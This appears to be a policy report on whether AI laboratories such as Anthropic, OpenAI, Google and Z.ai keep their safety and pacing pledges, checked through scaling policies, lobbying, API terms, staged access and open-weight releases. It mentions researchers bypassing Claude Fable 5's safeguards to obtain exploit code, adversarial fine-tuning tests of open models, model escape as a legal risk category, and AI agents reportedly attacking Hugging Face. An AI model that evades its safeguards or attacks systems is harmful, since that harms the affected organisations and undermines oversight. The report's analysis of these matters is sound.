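Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them. The pledge specified who would act, what they would do and when. But Anthropic judged whether the condition had been met, and its board could amend the policy, so the pledge depended on the leadership's willingness to keep it.

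Anthropic did keep part of the policy. In May 2025 it put into effect the ASL-3 safeguards, which guard mainly against theft of model weights and the use of models to make weapons of mass destruction. In its review of the policy, Anthropic counted this as a success, along with the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had gone on to write.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans, which it can change, and a report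 on the risks of its models every three to six months. Senior executives and the board must approve large advances in capability.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI accepted this on balance, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher. He said that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

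These judgements are compatible. If GovAI is right that Anthropic would not have kept the pledge under pressure, then dropping it changed little about what Anthropic would do, but people who had taken a job there because of the pledge had still been misled. Nine months after dropping it, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model without waiting for anyone else, a kind of step it no longer promised to take. The policy's wording was therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's behaviour both before and after the change.

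Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do. Mowshowitz cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet its own proposed rules, at least while it is ahead, voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic's trial waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, so the company does not yet meet those rules.

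### The leaked bill

A company's lobbying can also be compared with its public statements. On 16 October 2026, five weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

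Developers would also have to undergo periodic reviews by independent evaluators, whom they could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic based the draft on its June 2026 framework, which covered only the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), these are companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

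The override of state law angered people who had believed Anthropic when it wrote in June that Congress should not displace state law without a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI, objected that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws. Mowshowitz collects Bores's and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

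Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the bill would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model, because it would take that power from state courts and set a very high bar for federal ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, and he liked its provisions for continuing audits. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced that summer, and was surprised that auditors would not need a government licence. Without that requirement, he thought, they might compete to be the least bothersome. He also saw a legitimate reason to limit emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

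In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the override so that states would still help set standards for evaluators and help regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut a model down. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model, but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from Californian law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement.

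The draft did nothing to slow the industry down. Cimino said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. This is a fair excuse, since a month is a short time to write a law, but it also means that Anthropic's lobbying did not yet reflect its chief executive's ideas.

Anthropic's policy position partly caught up with its safety pledges on 30 November, when Amodei published principles that would let the authorities restrict the pace of AI development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and that companies which followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused. Critics probably contributed to this change. The next draft will need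 to examine whether Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress for the same things.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Cimino's answer did not satisfy Calvin. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that on 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine acts that he thought contradicted the company's message. Two days later, Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Mowshowitz sets out both lists, and the table sorts the items by the subject each relates to.

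| Bears on | Calvin's nine | Amodei's nine |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research; version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | None |
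| Misuse | None | Strict biological safeguards; the delayed general release of Mythos; the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies; the February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon |
| Lobbying | A letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, which Anthropic later walked back; the draft bill | Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law; an essay calling for government power to block releases; support for export controls on chips |
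| None of these | None | Detailed reports on its models and their risks; a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos to finish safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months as a result, but he did not claim that training slowed. Export controls are meant to slow China rather than Anthropic.

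The compliance framework could also go under misuse, since Anthropic describes it as covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This report lists it under pace because Calvin's complaint is about internal use, which can help a laboratory build its next models faster. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to keep the enforceable document modest and state their ambitions elsewhere.

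Even if a few items were classified differently, the two lists would barely overlap. Seven of Calvin's nine items are about pace, and none of Amodei's are. Amodei made a good case that Anthropic accepts disadvantages for the sake of safety. Its biological safeguards block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer rules, and this burden will last as long as the safeguards do. But a company can sacrifice a lot to prevent misuse while building stronger models as fast as it can, which was closer to Calvin's charge.

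Amodei answered that the first four items on Calvin's list were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the scaling policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the letter, the remark and the draft bill could have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz thinks the costs on Amodei's list were real, but that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

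An act that came before a statement can't break it and belongs in the baseline. But contracts for $500 billion of computing power will shape what Anthropic does for years, since a company that has to pay for chips will want to use them. How Anthropic uses that capacity will therefore help show whether it has slowed down. In October Amodei had no act of restraint on pace to list, but six weeks later he had the January delay.

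### Which pledges lasted

| Pledge | Can outsiders measure it? | Exit clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: eight safety practices | Partly, since companies mostly need not publish evidence | Lapses once regulation covers the same issues | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Yes | None | 12 of 20 companies by November 2025 |
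| Seoul, 2024: do not develop or deploy if the risk stays too high | No | Each company sets its own thresholds | No known use |
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | Hardly, since OpenAI judges the trigger | Details left to case-by-case agreements | Apparently never invoked |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of compute for superalignment | Only if OpenAI publishes figures | None | Reportedly not delivered; team dissolved |
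| OpenAI, 2025: relax safeguards only under stated conditions | Partly, since OpenAI must announce it | The clause is itself an exit | No announced use |
| Anthropic, 2023: ASL-3 safeguards | Partly | Anthropic can amend the policy | In effect since May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | No | Anthropic can amend the policy | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

The pledges that companies kept required work they could finish alone while carrying on with their main business, such as publishing a document or adding safeguards. Outsiders could usually see at least part of the result. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators shares these features, and Amodei writes that the company has begun working with some evaluators. The pledges that failed would have taken chips or time away from building stronger models, and outsiders could not measure compliance.

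Exit clauses made less difference than one might expect. The superalignment pledge had none and apparently failed anyway, while Anthropic could have amended its policy to avoid the ASL-3 safeguards but didn't. The causes are hard to separate because there are so few cases, and the pledges that were easy to check also tended to slow the labs only a little.

For a promise to publish something, the Seoul record suggests a starting estimate of about 60%, and more for these five laboratories, all of which published. For a promise to give up speed there are only two cases with a known outcome, the superalignment pledge and Anthropic's pledge to pause, and neither lasted. Two failures don't justify an estimate of zero. A common correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

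starting estimate = (pledges kept + 1) ÷ (pledges tested + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25%

The 25% estimate is close to the 20% in the earlier worked example, but adding or removing one pledge changes it a lot. Some people would leave out Anthropic's pledge because the company withdrew it openly and is not known to have broken it while it was in force. That would raise the estimate to 33%. If Anthropic keeps its promise not to start pretraining before January, one pledge out of three will have been kept, and the estimate will rise from 25% to 40%.

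## Checking API terms and access

API terms are easy to inspect, but laboratories change them often, usually for legal, regulatory, security or commercial reasons unrelated to the pace of AI development. Recognising a clause that would slow development is harder.

### Which documents to collect

For each laboratory, a checker needs dated copies of eight things:

- Commercial terms: the contract itself, including what customers may not build and when the laboratory may cut them off.
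- Usage policy: forbidden uses, and uses that carry conditions.
- Supported regions: the countries, and sometimes the owners, that the laboratory will not sell to.
- Identity checks: who has to prove who they are, and for which products.
- Access tiers: programmes that give vetted customers a model or function that others can't use.
- Rate limits: how much a customer may use in a minute, a day or a week.
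- Prices.
- Retirement notices: the dates on which older models go offline.

Rate limits and prices often reflect how much computing power a laboratory has to spare. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and after that they needed credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The limit applied to harmless and risky requests alike, which suggests that the reason was scarce chips or ordinary pricing. A retirement notice can even be evidence against a slowdown, since a laboratory often retires a model because it has a better one to sell.

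### Clauses that would slow development

The clearest pacing clause would limit the use of a model for AI research. It might read, "For 90 days after release, Customer may not use this model to train or improve a more capable general-purpose model." Amodei wants a waiting period for laboratories' own new models, but a laboratory could get around it by renting a rival's newest model in the meantime. A matching clause in the API terms would help prevent this.

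A laboratory could also promise to wait a fixed time after training a model before selling access to it. Customers would get the model later, but the laboratory itself would slow down only if its own researchers also had to wait to use it.

A right to withdraw a model for safety reasons would add little, because Anthropic, at least, has had something close to it for some time. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page from a service that keeps dated copies of companies' terms, describes a right to suspend API access, without liability, over a security or compliance issue. The page also reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a customer if the law forbids the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. A duty to withdraw a model would add more, because it would limit what the laboratory could choose to do. For example, the terms could require a laboratory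 to take a model offline within five days of an embedded evaluator finding that it had passed a stated threshold, and to refund customers if it failed to do so.

### How to compare two versions

The simplest method is to compare the last copy from before 12 September 2026 with the newest one, using software that marks every difference. Some old copies come from the laboratories. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June that year, is still online, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the version before it. ConductAtlas also calculates a hash for each copy, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does, so two copies with the same hash have the same wording.

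The date a policy takes effect can be misleading. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, but the tracker had recorded the new text on 9 October. Someone who looked only at the later date might take the policy for a response to the row over Anthropic's draft bill, which became public on 16 October. ConductAtlas also recorded a new Anthropic privacy policy on the day of Amodei's first essay, but this was a coincidence, since the document was dated 10 September and was about personal data.

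Automated summaries of changes are a poor substitute for the text. ConductAtlas' summary of Anthropic's new usage policy describes the policy's three categories, weapons provisions and Cyber Verification Program as new. But ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* shows that the September 2025 version already had the three categories, and ConductAtlas also holds an April 2026 copy that forbade customers to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Cyber Verification Program was already running too, though the earlier policy may not have mentioned it. A checker who trusted the summary would have counted three new restrictions within a month of the essay, when Anthropic had mostly reworded old ones.

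### What changed in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's commercial terms were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas last copied them, on 21 October 2026. The service had recorded no change since it began tracking them on 11 May. Nothing in the terms can therefore be a response to the September essay, unless Anthropic changed them after 21 October.

Anthropic changed its *Usage Policy*, but not in a way that slows development. The version online in late November forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's permission. It sets no other limit on using Claude for AI research, imposes no waiting period on customers and doesn't mention pacing. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may now warn or limit customers it suspects of breaking the rules, as well as throttle, suspend or terminate their access, and the policy now states that it does not rule out any industry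 as such.

The strictest conditions apply to uses that can hurt individuals. For example, if a bank uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI was involved. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. These rules are misuse safeguards in a broad sense. They may slow a bank or factory a little, but they don't affect how quickly Anthropic builds its next model.

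Anthropic widened access for security professionals less than four weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lets customers who do legitimate security work apply for looser safeguards. Until October 2026 the program had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. It also added Mythos, its strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, starting with Mythos 5.1. More customers could then apply to use Mythos, although Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access through other companies' platforms. This doesn't contradict Amodei's essay, which didn't call for changes to access.

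From 8 July 2026, Anthropic could require consumers to prove their identity, for example with a government document and a photo, but the rule did not apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

The lack of a pacing clause should probably count only slightly against Anthropic. My guess is that a laboratory that means to slow down has a 10% chance of adding a waiting period for AI research to its terms within eleven weeks, and that one that doesn't mean to has a 2% chance. A low chance in both cases seems right because none of the statements promised such a clause. If these figures are right, finding one would have multiplied the odds by five and raised the starting estimate for promises about speed from 25% to about 63%. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and lowers the estimate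 only to about 23%.

These results cover only Anthropic. To find out whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI changed their API terms after 12 September, someone would have to compare their documents in the same way.

### The ban on building competing models

Anthropic's ban on using its service to build competing products is weak evidence of pacing, though it can look like a limit on AI development. Under the company's terms for schools, customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. The evidence is weak partly because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already contained the ban in January of that year, more than two and a half years before Amodei's essay.

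Laboratories have a strong commercial reason to include this clause. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and gain some of the better model's skill far more cheaply than by starting from nothing. A laboratory racing ahead would want to forbid this just as much as a cautious one. The clause is therefore about equally likely whether or not the laboratory means to slow down, so it doesn't change the estimate in the odds calculation.

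The ban also doesn't restrict Anthropic, which is better placed than any customer to use Claude to build a stronger Claude. It doesn't cover all AI research by customers either. A university that isn't competing with Anthropic can use Claude to write training software or analyse experiments, though under the usage policy it needs permission to train a model of any kind on Claude's outputs.

The ban may slow some Chinese followers, which would give American laboratories a little more room to slow down. The ban would be better evidence of a slowdown if Anthropic extended it to all work on more capable models for a fixed period after each release and kept to the same period itself. Customers could then see their half of the arrangement in their contracts.

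### Seven restrictions and their purposes

Laboratories have restricted access to their models in many other ways. None of the seven cases below is clearly a pacing measure, and Google's is the only one that a laboratory clearly began after 12 September.

| Restriction | When | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | From September 2025 | Security |
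| Claude Mythos for selected partners only | February to June 2026 | Misuse safeguard |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Security, by government order |
| OpenAI's notice to Cursor | 28 August 2026 | Commerce |
| GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber functions | Early September 2026 | Misuse safeguard |
| Restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's vetted access for biology | In the policy published by October 2026 | Misuse safeguard |

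In September 2025, Anthropic extended its refusal to serve certain countries to companies from those countries that reached Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the law in countries such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever its offices are. Amodei later listed this refusal among the decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The cost is probably real and recurs for as long as the refusal lasts. But the refusal slows Chinese users of Claude rather than Anthropic, and it came a year too early to be a response to anything said in 2026.

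The Mythos case is the best example of a laboratory holding back a finished model. Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when better safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Constantin reports that until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Fable 5, released in June, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stricter safeguards. Mythos 5 itself still went only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Ending the hold when the safeguards were ready is what one would expect if its purpose was to prevent misuse.

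Anthropic applies strict biological safeguards by default, and qualified researchers can apply to have them adjusted through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Vetted access in biology therefore loosens a restriction, although the phrase suggests the opposite. Amodei said that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, which is a good reason for the default but is unrelated to the pace of training.

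OpenAI restricted one set of functions while selling the rest of the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a general rollout through ChatGPT and the API within days, and a programme, Daybreak, to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards over time. All of this came before Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, so it belongs in OpenAI's baseline.

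Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. Google announced it on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). That was 18 days after Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but Google could have restricted access anyway to test safeguards, spread the load on its chips or please its largest customers. How the restriction ends would help show which reason applied. Safety would be the likelier reason if Google opened access after publishing test results, and capacity would be likelier if it did so when new data centres came online.

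The Cursor notice is almost purely commercial. Cursor makes a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several companies. After SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. A laboratory has an obvious interest in not supplying a rival's subsidiary. According to the website AI Hackers, Anthropic had already cut off both OpenAI and the coding tool Windsurf in 2025.

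### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic opposed the year's most dramatic restriction. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government put both under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had only hours to comply, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, the only way it saw to comply.

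The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It later wrote that, in its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test.

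According to *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (Pygas, 2026), Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop all new frontier models from being deployed. So in June, Anthropic treated a general halt to deployment as an absurd result of a bad rule. This fits Amodei's later account of pacing, which excludes a halt.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days since the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.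 The computer security news site CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

Someone comparing access logs could easily mistake those 18 days for a safety pause. They don't show whether Anthropic was willing to slow down, because the company would have had to obey the order either way. The order may still have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because it covered the company's own employees who were not US citizens, whereas the restrictions that laboratories imposed on Mythos, Astra and Argon applied to customers.

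### Whether staged access slows anything

That difference underlies the main objection to staged access, which means offering a model first, or only, to selected customers. A laboratory that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, while rivals can neither rent it nor learn from its answers. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that is roughly right, the laboratory's own access affects the pace of development more than any customer's, and staged access does not limit it.

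The Mythos hold fits this objection well. For about four months, Anthropic had a model that most of the world could not use, and it had not yet announced any rule against using a new model to build the next one. If the company used Mythos for research from the start, the hold may have slowed every AI developer except Anthropic.

Defenders of the practice reply that it costs money, and there is no reason to doubt that Anthropic lost sales. But the lead Amodei thinks it gave up was over the products competitors were selling. While it waited, Anthropic still knew how to build the model and could keep learning from it. Lost sales could slow a laboratory by leaving it less money for chips, but four months without general sales of one model would hardly do that to a company whose investors were willing to make up the difference.

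The other reply is stronger. Staged access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers use the same model to exploit them. Other laboratories' models limit that time. In early October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. So the head start lasted at most about eight months from February, and less for anyone who wasn't among the first partners. Eight months is still a good deal of time to repair software, and putting an unprotected Mythos on general sale in February would have given attackers the same tool at once.

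Staged access can prevent a great deal of misuse without changing the pace of development. To count as pacing, it would also have to restrict the laboratory's own use of the model.

By the end of November Anthropic had taken some steps of that kind. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. The 14-day waiting period also applies inside the company, except to safety work. Neither measure appears in the API terms, and 14 days is much shorter than the four months Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale.

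Laboratories could make the difference visible by publishing two dates for each model:

internal head start = date customers get the model − date the laboratory starts using it for research

For Mythos, this head start would be about four months if Anthropic's researchers used it from February. A laboratory that delayed internal use and customer release by the same amount would slow itself and its customers equally. If it delayed only customer release, its head start would grow, even though the delay could look like caution from outside.

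### Wider access after the statements

The laboratories that endorsed pacing soon released new models to customers. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's share listing, lists these launches and concludes, "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule." Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

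These launches are evidence against a slowdown in sales, at least until Anthropic put new general releases on hold later in November. They are weaker evidence about training, because Anthropic must have trained most or all of Opus 5.5 before 12 September, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. The November models count slightly more against him, since Anthropic could have delayed them during the preceding eight weeks and apparently didn't.

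A price cut after a statement would also be a sign that a laboratory is not slowing down, because cheaper access usually means more use and possibly more revenue to spend on chips. But laboratories also cut prices because better chips and software make a model cheaper to run. Before counting a cut against a laboratory, a checker would want to see its prices falling faster than they did before the statement, or faster than prices at Meta, the comparison laboratory.

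## Checking releases of model weights

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 within hours of a government order. No order could cut off every user of GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published that summer, because anyone can run the model on computers that Z.ai doesn't control. Altman gave this as a reason for caution in July 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to publish weights of its own: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

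A stricter licence on a laboratory's next model doesn't change the licence on its last one. Apache 2.0, which both OpenAI and Meta have used, grants rights that the owner cannot revoke as long as the user follows the terms.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried similar training on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. A laboratory that publishes weights therefore has to guess how capable others could make the model. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", even though it had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

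In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The owner of a closed model could have responded by blocking such requests.

### Whether open weights speed up development

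Publishing weights helps other developers catch up, because they can build on a model that somebody else paid to train, or train a smaller one on its answers without signing an API contract that forbids it. A closed laboratory that slows down can also lose customers to open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Amodei would slow only as far as the lead over China allows, so each strong Chinese release reduces the slowdown he is offering.

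A laboratory that keeps its weights private can still train its next model just as fast. It may even train it faster, because customers who can't download the current model have to pay to use it, and the laboratory can spend that money on chips. Keeping weights private may also do little to slow the laboratories behind it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai made GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, Z.ai caught up partly by using closed models as a customer would, without access to their weights.

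Withholding a model's weights is mainly a safeguard against misuse. The laboratory can still withdraw the model later, unless someone steals the weights, a risk Anthropic cited when it delayed pretraining. Outsiders can infer little from this decision about how fast the laboratory itself is moving. Publishing weights is equally weak evidence of its speed, since a laboratory could release an old model while training its next one more slowly.

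### The case for publishing

People who favour open weights don't consider releasing them a lapse in safety. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, Altman said he hoped they would "enable new kinds of research" and put AI into as many hands as possible, according to Fortune (2025). Outside researchers can look inside a downloaded model and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, which an API rarely allows. Some of these researchers work on alignment, the problem Amodei wants more time for.

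In a post on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that a small number of companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and that giving more people access to advanced models would prevent this. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that he described a balance of power favouring people as the foundation for addressing safety risks. On this view, a slowdown that left all the strongest models with a few American companies could make the world less safe.

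Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, makes a more practical argument. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, it defended itself with GLM-5.2 because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. He says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

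Delangue's example is real, but Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers. Papadatos is probably right about the hospital. Either way, someone who accepts the case for open weights can publish a model and still sincerely want frontier training to slow down. An open release after September 2026 would therefore not by itself break a promise about pacing.

### What to record about a release

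For every release, a checker should write down four things:

- Date and licence. A licence may allow almost anything, as Apache 2.0 and MIT do, or forbid commercial use or the training of other models.
- The capability gap between the release and the laboratory's best closed model.
- Whether the release includes the unaltered base model, which is the result of pretraining before later stages teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A base model saves other developers the largest expense and has no trained refusals to remove. xAI published Grok-1 in this form in 2024, while OpenAI published only the finished versions of gpt-oss.
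- Any reason the laboratory gave for delaying or refusing a release, and when it gave it.

A lab's reason for delaying a weight release is easier to check if it comes with a test and an end date. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and selected security partners tried the model. It then published the weights under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI set no end date when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 over security concerns, though it published the models in early August.

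OpenAI also described a test that other laboratories could copy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be good at harmful tasks, such as planning cyberattacks, to see how dangerous an altered copy could become. OpenAI concluded that even the altered model fell short of the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. This is better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, because attackers will alter the copies they download. But the result applies to the training methods of 2025, and the GLM-5.3 case suggests that later methods could make the same weights more capable.

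### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day in that period, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

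The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open models. The researchers repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the index to allow for uncertainty, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis found a lag of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models had, if anything, fallen slightly further behind.

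The true lag may be longer. Closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers optimise for the public ones. GLM-5.3 may be an example of this. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch's cyber index put it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

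Government testers found a similar lag for the previous model, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged it about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at narrow cyber tasks, but only as good as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at longer ones. This put it four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", which is compatible with a short lag if closed models are improving quickly.

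A lag of four to seven months limits what a closed laboratory can achieve by withholding weights. If the pattern holds, people will be able to download a model about as capable as the withheld one within a year. But the lag doesn't show how much open weights help laboratories catch up, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and buy their own chips.

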